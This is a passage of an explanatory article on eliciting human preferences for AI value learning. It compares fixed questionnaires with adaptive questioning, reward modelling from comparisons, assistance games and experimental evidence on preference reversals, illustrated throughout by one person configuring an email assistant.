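# Eliciting human preferences for AI value learning: fixed questionnaires versus interactive elicitation

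## What fixed and interactive elicitation are

Value learning means building an AI system's objective from evidence about what people want, instead of writing the objective by hand. Much of that evidence comes from asking people. A fixed questionnaire asks every respondent the same questions, written in advance. Interactive elicitation covers methods that choose each question based on earlier answers, let people react to what a system produces, or both. Researchers disagree about which approach gives better evidence, partly because they disagree about whether people have settled preferences to report.

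Suppose Ruth, who manages rental flats, wants an assistant program to sort her email. She fills in a questionnaire, rating ten statements from 1 to 5. She gives a 5 to "Archive newsletters without asking me" and a 1 to "Delete messages that look unimportant". Anyone can compare her ten ratings with those of a thousand other people, or with her own next year, but the ratings don't cover any kind of message that the questionnaire's writer did not think of.

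An adaptive interview might start from the same statement about newsletters. Ruth agrees with it, and the interviewer asks whether there is any newsletter she would be sorry to miss. She names the council's licensing bulletin, because she was once fined for missing a deadline. The interviewer then asks about other mail from the council. The transcript now contains a rule, an exception and the reason for the exception. Her neighbour would have got different questions, so the two transcripts could not be compared item by item.

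Or Ruth can use the assistant for a week and move messages back when it misplaces them. By Friday the log has fourteen moves. Nine concern price quotes from plumbers and electricians, which came up in neither the questionnaire nor the interview. The log doesn't record her reasons, and it is hard to interpret the messages she left in place, since she may have approved of the sorting or never looked at it. Also, on Monday she did not want her messages bundled into a daily digest, but by Friday she likes the digest. She may have had that preference all along without knowing it, or using the assistant may have created it.

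### Preferences, values and value learning

At its simplest, a preference is an ordering of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. These can conflict. For example, Ruth opens her sister's messages first and enjoys them most, but she thinks a tenant's report of a gas leak belongs at the top. A program that learned only from the order in which she opens her mail would wrongly rank her sister's messages above the report.

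A value is the kind of reason Ruth would give, such as fairness to tenants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat values as the most abstract of four layers of preference, and a relatively persistent one. The other layers are momentary wants, practical goals and commitments tied to a person's identity. Knowing the value behind a preference matters when a new sort of message arrives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system that knows which options a person preferred, but not why, is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in a way the person would endorse.

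Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often does not distinguish values from preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They grew their sample from four well-known papers, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sampling partly explains the high share of preference-based work. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but that figure deserves little weight because the annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time.

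Value learning has a wider aim than sorting email. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a paper in which Nate Soares discusses how to build a system that learns what to value. He starts from the premise that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and the program might fit human intentions poorly. A forum post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the task as defining the behaviour people would want, and allows arbitrarily many questions to a human, whereas Ruth will tolerate perhaps ten. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

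The sample can consist of stated preferences, which are what a person says they want or would choose, or revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices suggest they want. Ruth's questionnaire and interview give stated preferences, while her corrections give revealed ones. Choices also need interpretation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that behaviour alone, even with a rule favouring simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is acting against their own preferences.

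Paid judgments of AI outputs do not fit neatly under either "revealed preference" or "stated preference". Smart and colleagues trace the method to the economic theory of revealed preference. But a contractor who picks the better of two answers does not have to rely on that answer, so "stated preference", the term the developers of one such system used, fits better.

### How comparisons train a reward model

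That system was InstructGPT, and the method behind it starts with people comparing two examples of a system's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and in some tasks people found comparing easier than giving a score. The researchers used the answers to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs or actions, and then trained the system to earn high scores.

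In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used the same approach to make the language model GPT-3 follow instructions. A team of 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, according to Shi (2026) in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

The step from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

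P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If archiving a newsletter has a score of 2 for Ruth and leaving it in the inbox has a score of 1, the model predicts that she will choose archiving with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the scores differed by 2, the probability would be 0.88. Adding five to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

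Nobody sees the scores directly, so training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If Ruth picks archiving, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If she picks the inbox, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

The formula makes several assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator answered. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. It can work partly because a reward model only needs to put options in the right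 order, even if the exact probabilities are off, as Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

Sometimes a person's choices don't fit any ranking. Suppose Ruth chooses archiving over the inbox, the inbox over a "read later" folder, and the folder over archiving, each 80% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the closest fit the model allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So when the model is wrong about a person, the scores it learns depend on which questions were asked. If all three pairs appear equally often, the three scores are equal and the model predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair. If the data contain mostly comparisons of archiving with the inbox, archiving comes out ahead.

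Some information never reaches the model. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those cases out of the training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this inability to compare as a real feature of human preferences, which arises when options are good in ways that can't be measured on a common scale.

### Three features behind the word "interactive"

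Follow-up questions can clarify an ambiguous preference. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The user might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and one more question would settle it. Follow-up questions are also useful because people lack perfect introspection, struggle to put some preferences into words and fail to foresee unusual cases.

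Li and colleagues classify methods by whether questions can change with the user's responses and whether users label examples or answer freely. The week with the assistant differs in that Ruth sees the sorting, so it calls for a third distinction, exposure. Adaptive questions depend on the respondent's earlier answers, and open-ended answers are in the respondent's own words. Exposure means that people see or use what a system produces before or while they say what they want from it.

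| Method | Adaptive questions | Open-ended answers | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | No | No | No |
| Computerised adaptive test | Yes | No | No |
| Open-ended survey | No | Yes | No |
| AI-led interview | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Output ratings | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |

A computerised adaptive test gives a harder question after a right answer, and the same technique can choose questions about attitudes. An open-ended survey counts as a fixed questionnaire because everyone gets the same questions, even though their replies differ. Output ratings count as interactive because raters see what the system produces. They can also be adaptive, as when Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs of clips about which their reward model was most uncertain. An AI-led interview about AI is hard to classify in the last column, because the interviewee watches a system at work throughout.

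The table also shows why simply comparing "fixed" and "interactive" methods can mislead. An AI-led interview differs from a rating scale in at least two columns. If the interview predicts people's choices better, the reason may be the follow-up questions, the free-form answers, or just the larger amount of text. To isolate the effect of adaptive questions, an experimenter has to keep the topic, the answer format and the respondent's time the same and vary only how the questions are chosen.

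### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again in the same circumstances. Validity is how well an answer measures what it is meant to measure. If Ruth gives newsletters a 5 in March and again in April, her answer is reliable. But if she moved most of the archived newsletters back to her inbox in between, the 5 was a poor measure of what she wants from the assistant. Low reliability also limits validity, because an answer that changes every time is of little use for prediction.

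One test of validity is to check a model's predictions against held-out choices, which are choices the researcher has kept from the model. The researcher could fit a model to Ruth's questionnaire and use it to predict her corrections on Thursday and Friday. If 90% of all users archive newsletters, a score of 90% would be no better than that of a guess that ignores Ruth. That guess is the population baseline, a prediction for an individual based only on the average or majority answer of others. A method has learned something about Ruth in particular only if it beats this baseline.

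### Do people have preferences to report?

On the measurement view, people have preferences that good standard questions can measure and compare. This doesn't require people to answer perfectly, since the Bradley-Terry model allows for noise. An advantage of identical wording is that when Ruth and her neighbour answer the same item differently, the difference can't come from their having been asked different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the idea that people act to satisfy fixed preferences, but grant that it has been wildly successful as a foundation for economics. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as labellers who had. Judgements made up at random would not carry over like that, although the result is evidence of what contractors have in common rather than how individuals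 differ.

On the construction view, people form many preferences about AI only when someone questions them or when they encounter the system's behaviour. They form these constructed preferences while answering or choosing, rather than retrieving them from memory. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different orderings of the same options. Simon (2008) repeats an image from earlier decision research, in which preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. Kanwal and Tran apply the argument to AI and conclude that elicitation is itself an intervention. They rely on older research and report no new experiment, but their argument has some force for novel technology. Ruth, for example, has decided for years which tenant to ring first, but she has never had to decide how much an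 assistant may do out of her sight.

The construction view does not automatically favor interactive methods. A follow-up question about fines may draw out a worry Ruth already had, or it may give her a new one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a position between these two. They propose that people first evaluate options by several values, then weigh those values against each other in the particular situation, and then decide. Ruth's wish for a quiet inbox and her fear of missing a deadline could both stay steady while how much each one matters to her changes from day to day. A questionnaire that measured her values well might then still predict her choices badly.

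Changed answers alone do not show that elicitation constructs preferences. With the scores of 2 and 1 from the example above, two independent answers from Ruth would disagree about 39% of the time, even if nothing in her had changed. Evidence for construction has to show that answers shift in a predictable direction with the wording, the order or the method of asking. Evidence for measurement would be answers that stay the same despite such changes, remain stable months later and predict held-out choices better than the population baseline does.

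A change after exposure is harder to interpret because people also learn facts about a system by using it. Even someone with settled values will revise their opinion of the digest after finding out what a digest is. Randomly assigning the order of exposure can help. Half of a group tries a cautious assistant and then a bold one, and the other half tries them in the opposite order, so everyone ends up having used both. If use only informs people about what suits them, the two halves should finish with the same preferences on average. A lasting gap would mean that the order had partly shaped their preferences.

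## Theory: when the next question should depend on the last answer

Suppose for now that the measurement view is right and Ruth has settled preferences. The task is then to find them in as few questions as possible. Choosing each question based on her earlier answers sometimes greatly reduces the number needed and sometimes doesn't reduce it at all. In simple cases, we can work out which with a little arithmetic.

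### What a question is worth

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about a person that a question would bring. Let θ stand for the unknown preference. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), in units called bits. Sixteen equally likely possibilities make 4 bits, and a certainty makes 0. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review methods for planning experiments and give a general definition. For a question q with possible answers y, it comes to

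EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

The sum weights the uncertainty that would remain after each answer by how likely that answer is. A program can calculate this for every question on its list before Ruth answers any of them. It asks the question with the highest value, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) calls this the dominant criterion for adaptive design in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences.

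The same quantity has another form:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | θ, q)

Here the gain is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew θ. In practice, according to slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the model should be uncertain and the person should be able to give a clear answer. If Ruth would have to toss a coin to decide, her answer is unpredictable but carries no information about her.

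### Sixteen possible spending limits

Ruth is willing to let the assistant accept quotes from tradespeople without asking her, up to some limit. Suppose her limit is equally likely to be any of 16 amounts, from £50 to £800 in steps of £50, and every question has the form "May it accept a quote of £450?" A yes leaves the eight limits from £450 upwards and a no leaves the eight below, so this question gives 1 bit of information. A question about £100 would give only 0.34 bits on average, because the answer is yes for 15 of the 16 limits.

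If her limit is £300, she says no to £450, yes to £250, no to £350 and yes to £300. That settles it in four answers, and any other limit would also have taken four. A fixed list needs all 15 cut points from £100 to £800. Without the question about £300, for example, nobody could tell a limit of £250 from one of £300. (The question about £50 is useless, since everyone says yes.)

The advantage of adaptive questions grows quickly with the number of possibilities. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2010) uses this kind of threshold problem to show that the best fixed list can require exponentially more questions than the best adaptive strategy. With 1,024 possible limits, a fixed list takes 1,023 questions, while halving the remaining range with each question takes 10.

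These figures apply when the questioner wants the exact limit. If an approximate limit will do, a short fixed list does much better. Four fixed questions, at £200, £350, £500 and £650, divide the 16 limits into bands of three or four. They yield 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits from four adaptive questions. But if the assistant takes a limit from the middle of Ruth's band, it will be wrong by at most £50, or £100 in the top band, which she might not mind.

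Halving also works for some questions of value. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, consider how a person weighs losses that fall on different groups. They assume that the person judges a plan by

M = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + …)^(1/p)

where s is each group's loss, w is its known weight and p is unknown. At p = 1 only the average loss counts, and as p grows the judgement depends more and more on the group that loses most. Suppose plan A costs two equally weighted groups 5 each, while plan B costs one group 1 and the other 8. Someone who cares about the average prefers B (4.5 against 5), and someone who cares only about the worst-off group prefers A (5 against 8). The two plans tie at a p of about 1.35, so a choice of A shows that p is higher than that. Every such choice is a cut point, just like a quote of £450, and Becquey and colleagues prove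 that the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the search.

### When earlier answers do not help

Now consider four unrelated matters: whether Ruth wants newsletters archived, calendar invitations accepted, receipts forwarded to her accountant and birthday reminders switched off. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and none helps to predict another. There are again 16 possibilities and 4 bits of uncertainty, but this time four fixed questions are enough to resolve all of it. Each question is worth 1 bit whatever the answers to the others, so there is no reason to change the list.

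With the spending limits, a person who says no to £450 would also say no to any larger quote, so adaptive questioning saves time by skipping the questions about larger quotes. When traits are unrelated, one answer doesn't predict another, so no questions can be skipped. Real attitudes probably fall somewhere in between, since a person who lets an assistant delete newsletters will usually let it archive them too.

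Even when traits are unrelated, adaptivity can help if the goal isn't to learn all of them. If Ruth only needs to find one kind of message to hand over for a trial, the questioner can stop at her first yes. This benefit is limited for one class of problems with independent outcomes and diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) cites a proof that, for these problems, the best fixed plan achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best adaptive plan does.

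Numerical ratings give a less obvious case. Suppose θ is the weight Ruth puts on a quick reply, and her rating of an example is y = xθ + noise. The number x measures how much the example tests that weight, and the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed variance σ². If the uncertainty about θ starts as a bell curve with variance v, then after n ratings its variance is

1 / [1/v + (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/σ²]

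Ruth's ratings change the estimate of θ but not its precision, because the formula for the variance does not include them. With v = 4, σ² = 1 and x = 1, one rating reduces the variance from 4 to 0.8 whether it is high or low, and a second reduces it to 0.44. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) gives the version for many weights, where the remaining uncertainty again depends only on the design.

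The best sequence of questions can therefore be written in advance. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad, 2026) makes this point about Gaussian processes, a more flexible family of models that scientists use to map how a measurement varies. As long as the model's settings stay fixed, a program that picks the most uncertain point each time produces the same sequence whether or not it sees the results. Refitting the settings after every round changed little in the paper's tests. When only a few measurements were allowed, choosing points one at a time could do worse than a design fixed in advance, because the program kept measuring at the edges of the range. The paper is about physical experiments, but the algebra would be the same for Ruth's ratings.

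This result also depends on the aim, because the formula concerns how well one knows the weights overall. Someone looking for the arrangement Ruth likes best would still benefit from following up on the ones she has rated highly.

### Wrong answers

Halving is efficient because it trusts every answer, and Guillory and Bilmes acknowledge that assuming no noise is a limitation. Suppose instead that Ruth gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, through haste or misreading. Even a perfectly balanced question then yields at most

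1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

At that rate, 4 bits take 7.5 answers, so it takes at least about eight questions to be nearly sure of her limit, compared with four if she makes no mistakes.

Plain halving finds the right limit only if all four answers are correct, which happens 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. If Ruth's limit is £300 and she taps yes to £450 by mistake, the next questions are about £650, £550 and £500. She correctly says no to each, and the program settles on £450. It can't detect the mistake from her answers, because each of the 16 possible patterns of four answers fits some limit.

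The simplest remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. Each step is then right 97% of the time and the whole search 89% of the time, but it takes 12 questions. A better method is to track probabilities. After a no to £450, the program still gives the upper half a 10% chance, and it returns there if later answers make that half more likely.

If Ruth instead answers a fixed list of all 15 questions once, with the same error rate, and the analyst picks the limit that best fits her answers, that limit is right about 74% of the time. This is less accurate than the 12 adaptive questions, but the list makes many slips visible, since a lone no at £150 among a run of yeses looks like a mistake. All these figures assume that errors are independent. If Ruth has misunderstood what "accept" means, she will give the same wrong answer each time she is asked the same question.

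### Adaptive tests and comparable scores

Computerised adaptive testing applies the same reasoning to a trait that varies by degrees, such as willingness to delegate. A common basis for it is the Rasch model, which gives each person a level U and each item a difficulty d:

P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(U − d))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an item in place of the second option. "Archive newsletters" would have low difficulty, because even cautious people agree to it, and "Pay invoices without asking me" would have high difficulty.

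If p is the probability of a yes, one answer carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information, which adds up over items and limits how precise an estimate can be. An answer carries the most information, 0.25 units, when a yes and a no are equally likely, and only 0.09 units when p = 0.9. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 items at p = 0.5 but 45 items at p = 0.9. The precision of a yes/no test, unlike that of the numerical ratings, depends on where the person falls on the scale. Adaptive questions help here because only the person's answers can show where that is.

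The test starts from a guess, usually the average. Suppose U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The program picks an item of difficulty 0, and Ruth says yes. The update rule on the Stanford slides then raises the estimate by 0.4. This is the difference between her answer (1) and the predicted probability of a yes (0.5), divided by the information so far (0.25 from the item plus 1 from the starting assumption). The next item should therefore have a difficulty near 0.4. The program continues until the standard error is small enough or Ruth wants to stop.

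Ruth and her neighbour may have no items in common, but their scores remain comparable because a score depends on the difficulty of the items as well as on the answers. If Ruth agrees with four out of eight items of difficulty 1, and her neighbour agrees with four out of eight of difficulty −1, Ruth's score will be near 1 and her neighbour's near −1.

To estimate how difficult each item is, test designers first give the items to a large group of people, with enough overlap between the sets different people receive to place every item on one scale. So an adaptive test usually begins with a round of fixed questionnaires. It also requires an item to be equally difficult for everyone at the same level of the trait. Suppose landlords are as willing to delegate as other people but hesitate over "Pay invoices without asking me" because the tax office audits them. Landlords who get that item will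 then score too low. A follow-up question that an interviewer makes up on the spot has no known difficulty, so it can't contribute to a comparable score in this way.

### Adaptive conjoint analysis

A person's preferences often depend on several features at once. In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, researchers describe products as bundles of features, ask people to choose between bundles or rate them, and estimate from the answers how much each feature contributes. In the adaptive version, respondents typically begin by saying which features matter to them and how much. A program uses these answers as a first estimate and builds pairs of bundles that involve a real trade-off for that respondent. After each answer, it revises the estimate and builds the next pair.

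Suppose Ruth is choosing between assistants. From her first answers, the program estimates that saving £10 a month is worth 2 points to her, with a variance of 1. It estimates that having the assistant ask before deleting anything is also worth 2 points, but it is less sure of this, with a variance of 4. If it offers her two assistants that differ only in price, by £10 a month, the predicted gap is 2 points. She then has an 88% chance of choosing the cheaper one, so her choice would reveal little. If it instead offers a cheap assistant that deletes without asking and one that costs £10 a month more but asks first, the predicted gap is zero.

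The Stanford slides give a formula for scoring such pairs:

score = ln(1 + p(1 − p) × V)

Here p is the predicted chance that she picks one of the two, and V is the current variance of the gap between them. The pair that differs only in price scores ln(1 + 0.105 × 1) = 0.10. The pair with the trade-off scores ln(1 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.81, about eight times as much. A 50% prediction is not enough for a high score, because two identical assistants also have p = 0.5, but their V is zero and so they score zero.

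The answer format affects whether later questions should depend on earlier answers. If Ruth rates how strongly she prefers one bundle and the analyst fits a linear model with constant Gaussian noise, her ratings don't affect how precisely the weights are estimated, so the analyst could have chosen the pairs beforehand. Her first answers might still help the analyst leave out features she doesn't care about.

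### Planning beyond the next question

The procedures so far pick the question that looks best at the moment. Rainforth and colleagues point out that this is generally not optimal, because a question also affects how useful later questions can be. For example, a program that looks only one step ahead won't ask Ruth whether she lets flats or only lives in one, because the answer reveals almost nothing about how she wants her email sorted. But that answer determines which later questions about tenants make sense.

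Rainforth and colleagues describe a newer approach, deep adaptive design, which trains a neural network in advance to maximise the information gained from the whole sequence of questions. The network takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question almost at once. The same network can serve every participant, and in published tests this approach has outperformed choosing one question at a time. Guillory and Bilmes cite a proof that limits how badly choosing one question at a time can do. When answers are free of error, asking whichever question rules out the most possibilities for the effort it requires takes at most ln N times as much total effort as any other strategy, where N is the number of possibilities. For 16 possible limits, that factor is 2.8.

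### Assistance games

These methods all ask first and then act, whereas in an assistance game, learning what a person wants is part of helping them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the human knows these probabilities too. At each step, both observe the state of the world and act, and each sees the other's action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot tracks only the current state and its updated probabilities for θ.

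An assistant that maximizes expected reward will ask a question, without being programmed to, when it expects the answer to raise the reward by more than the interruption lowers it. Suppose the right plan for Ruth's afternoon is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and an interruption subtracts 1. The assistant has two candidate plans and is 60% sure of one of them. If it goes ahead with that plan, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first and Ruth answers correctly, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. At 95% confidence, going ahead is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 9, so it should go ahead without asking. The break-even point is 90%.

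Asking is worth less when the answer may be wrong. If Ruth gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking her and following her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the break-even point falls to 80%.

A program that valued only expected information gain would interrupt her even at 95% confidence, because an error-free answer still brings 0.29 bits. It would also value a bit about the colour of the folders as highly as a bit about which tenant has a gas leak. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), following Shah and colleagues, notes that an assistant that learns while acting has the advantage of being able to reduce its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions. For example, it can start archiving newsletters today and ask about the council's bulletin when one arrives.

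Guillory and Bilmes prove that a method that identifies the person's exact type before acting can take many times more effort than one that learns only what the task requires. In their computer tests on real social networks, the gap was much smaller, and in some tests it disappeared.

How a system should interpret a person's behaviour depends on her strategy in the game. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this, and that started with all values of θ equally likely, concludes that θ is somewhere below a half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items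 are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that interprets this as a sign that she has little preference between them will make 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

When people know that a system is learning from them, they can benefit from teaching it. In her first week, Ruth may correct a trivial mistake that she would normally ignore, because she expects the assistant to learn from the correction. If the assistant treated the correction as a revealed preference, it would overestimate how much the mistake bothered her.

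Working out the best strategy for both players is hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work mostly involved about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 yes/no answers, so an assistant there has to rely heavily on prior knowledge and on watching the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games and presents efficient methods that achieve close to 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

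### Preferences that the model leaves out, or that change

All these calculations assume that the true preference is among the possibilities considered at the start. Suppose Ruth also distrusts very cheap quotes and wants to see anything under £150 herself. No single limit describes this. Using halving, the assistant asks her about £450, £250, £350 and £300, gets the same answers as before, and concludes that her limit is £300. It then accepts a £60 quote for rewiring a kitchen. The fixed list of 15 questions would have included £100, and her no would have looked odd enough to check. The extra questions that seemed wasteful would have revealed here that the model was wrong.

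Rainforth and colleagues regard reliance on a possibly wrong model as a serious practical weakness of adaptive design. The program uses the model both to choose which data to collect and to interpret them, and the model's probabilities don't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong. Occasionally the program fails catastrophically, repeating similar questions and producing a poor dataset. In their extreme example, the model assumes a straight-line relationship, so the most informative questions under that model are always at the two ends of the range. The program never tests the middle, where a curve would show up. They add that data collected to suit one model may be poorly suited to other purposes. This matters if researchers later want to reuse people's answers to train a different system.

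In an assistance game, the assistant acts directly on the same error. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong model of what a person wants can lead an assistant to do serious harm. It proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's ability to influence what happens, without estimating a reward.

The calculations also assume that the preference never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same assumption, calling θ a "static" parameter that the human knows from the start. Suppose Ruth's limit is £300 in March and rises to £500 by June because she has come to trust the assistant. A program that took her March answers as error-free has given £500 a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later answer can raise it. A program that allows for 10% errors can recover, but it treats her change of mind as a series of mistakes.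 Two of her March answers count against £500, so it takes two new answers in favour of £500 to make the limits equally likely again. Becquey and colleagues had a related problem with language models, because the value of p that their search found depended on where it had started.

Some researchers have relaxed this assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets the human's private information change from round to round, although the human still knows it each time. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) goes further by considering people who are still learning what they like. In its simulations, an assistant that correctly modelled how a person was learning improved the results, but one that assumed the person already knew their preferences could do worse than no assistant.

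## Experiments and repeated surveys: do people have stable preferences to report?

The halving method works only if Ruth has a spending limit to find. Since about 1970, researchers have tested such assumptions by asking people about the same options in two different ways and comparing the answers. Others have asked the same people the same question again days or weeks later.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

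Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for average winnings of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for average winnings of $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

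If both answers came from a single ranking, a student who chose the safe bet would also ask a higher price for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran two more experiments. In one, people gave the highest price they would pay for a bet, and in the other, they played the bets for money on a roulette wheel.

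| Experiment | Participants | Prices | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real play | 56% | 11% |

The first percentage is out of the safe bets chosen, and the second is out of the long shots chosen. The 14 people who played for money received long individual instructions. They saw every bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Even so, six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so sometimes.

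Careless answers would also produce some mismatches, so Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could explain all of them. They supposed that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and reports the opposite by mistake at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which students chose the safe bet and priced it higher, and b the share in which they chose it but priced the long shot higher. Let c be the share in which they chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher, and d the share in which they chose the long shot and priced it higher. Whatever the two error rates are, it follows that

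p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

In the first experiment the shares were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which gives a p(1 − p) of about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5, so no combination of error rates fits the data. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. Indifference is an unlikely explanation too, because students who reversed had rated their original preference just as strong as students who did not.

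Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use a bet's features differently in the two tasks. When choosing, they can compare chance with chance and loss with loss. When naming a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people put a higher price on the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but the prizes made no difference to which bet they chose (−0.03). The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) likewise concludes that payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choice.

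Economists had reason to doubt the result because most of the students were answering hypothetical questions. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, repeated the work with several changes in method, and the reversals persisted under all of them, according to Collins and James (2015). Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

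This evidence supports the construction view because the answers shift in a predictable direction with the method of asking. Ruth could rank two assistants one way when asked "Which of these two assistants would you rather have?" and the opposite way when asked "What would you pay a month for each?" Asking both questions more carefully would not tell the researcher which ranking to use.

### Arbitrary numbers

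In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might decide a real purchase.

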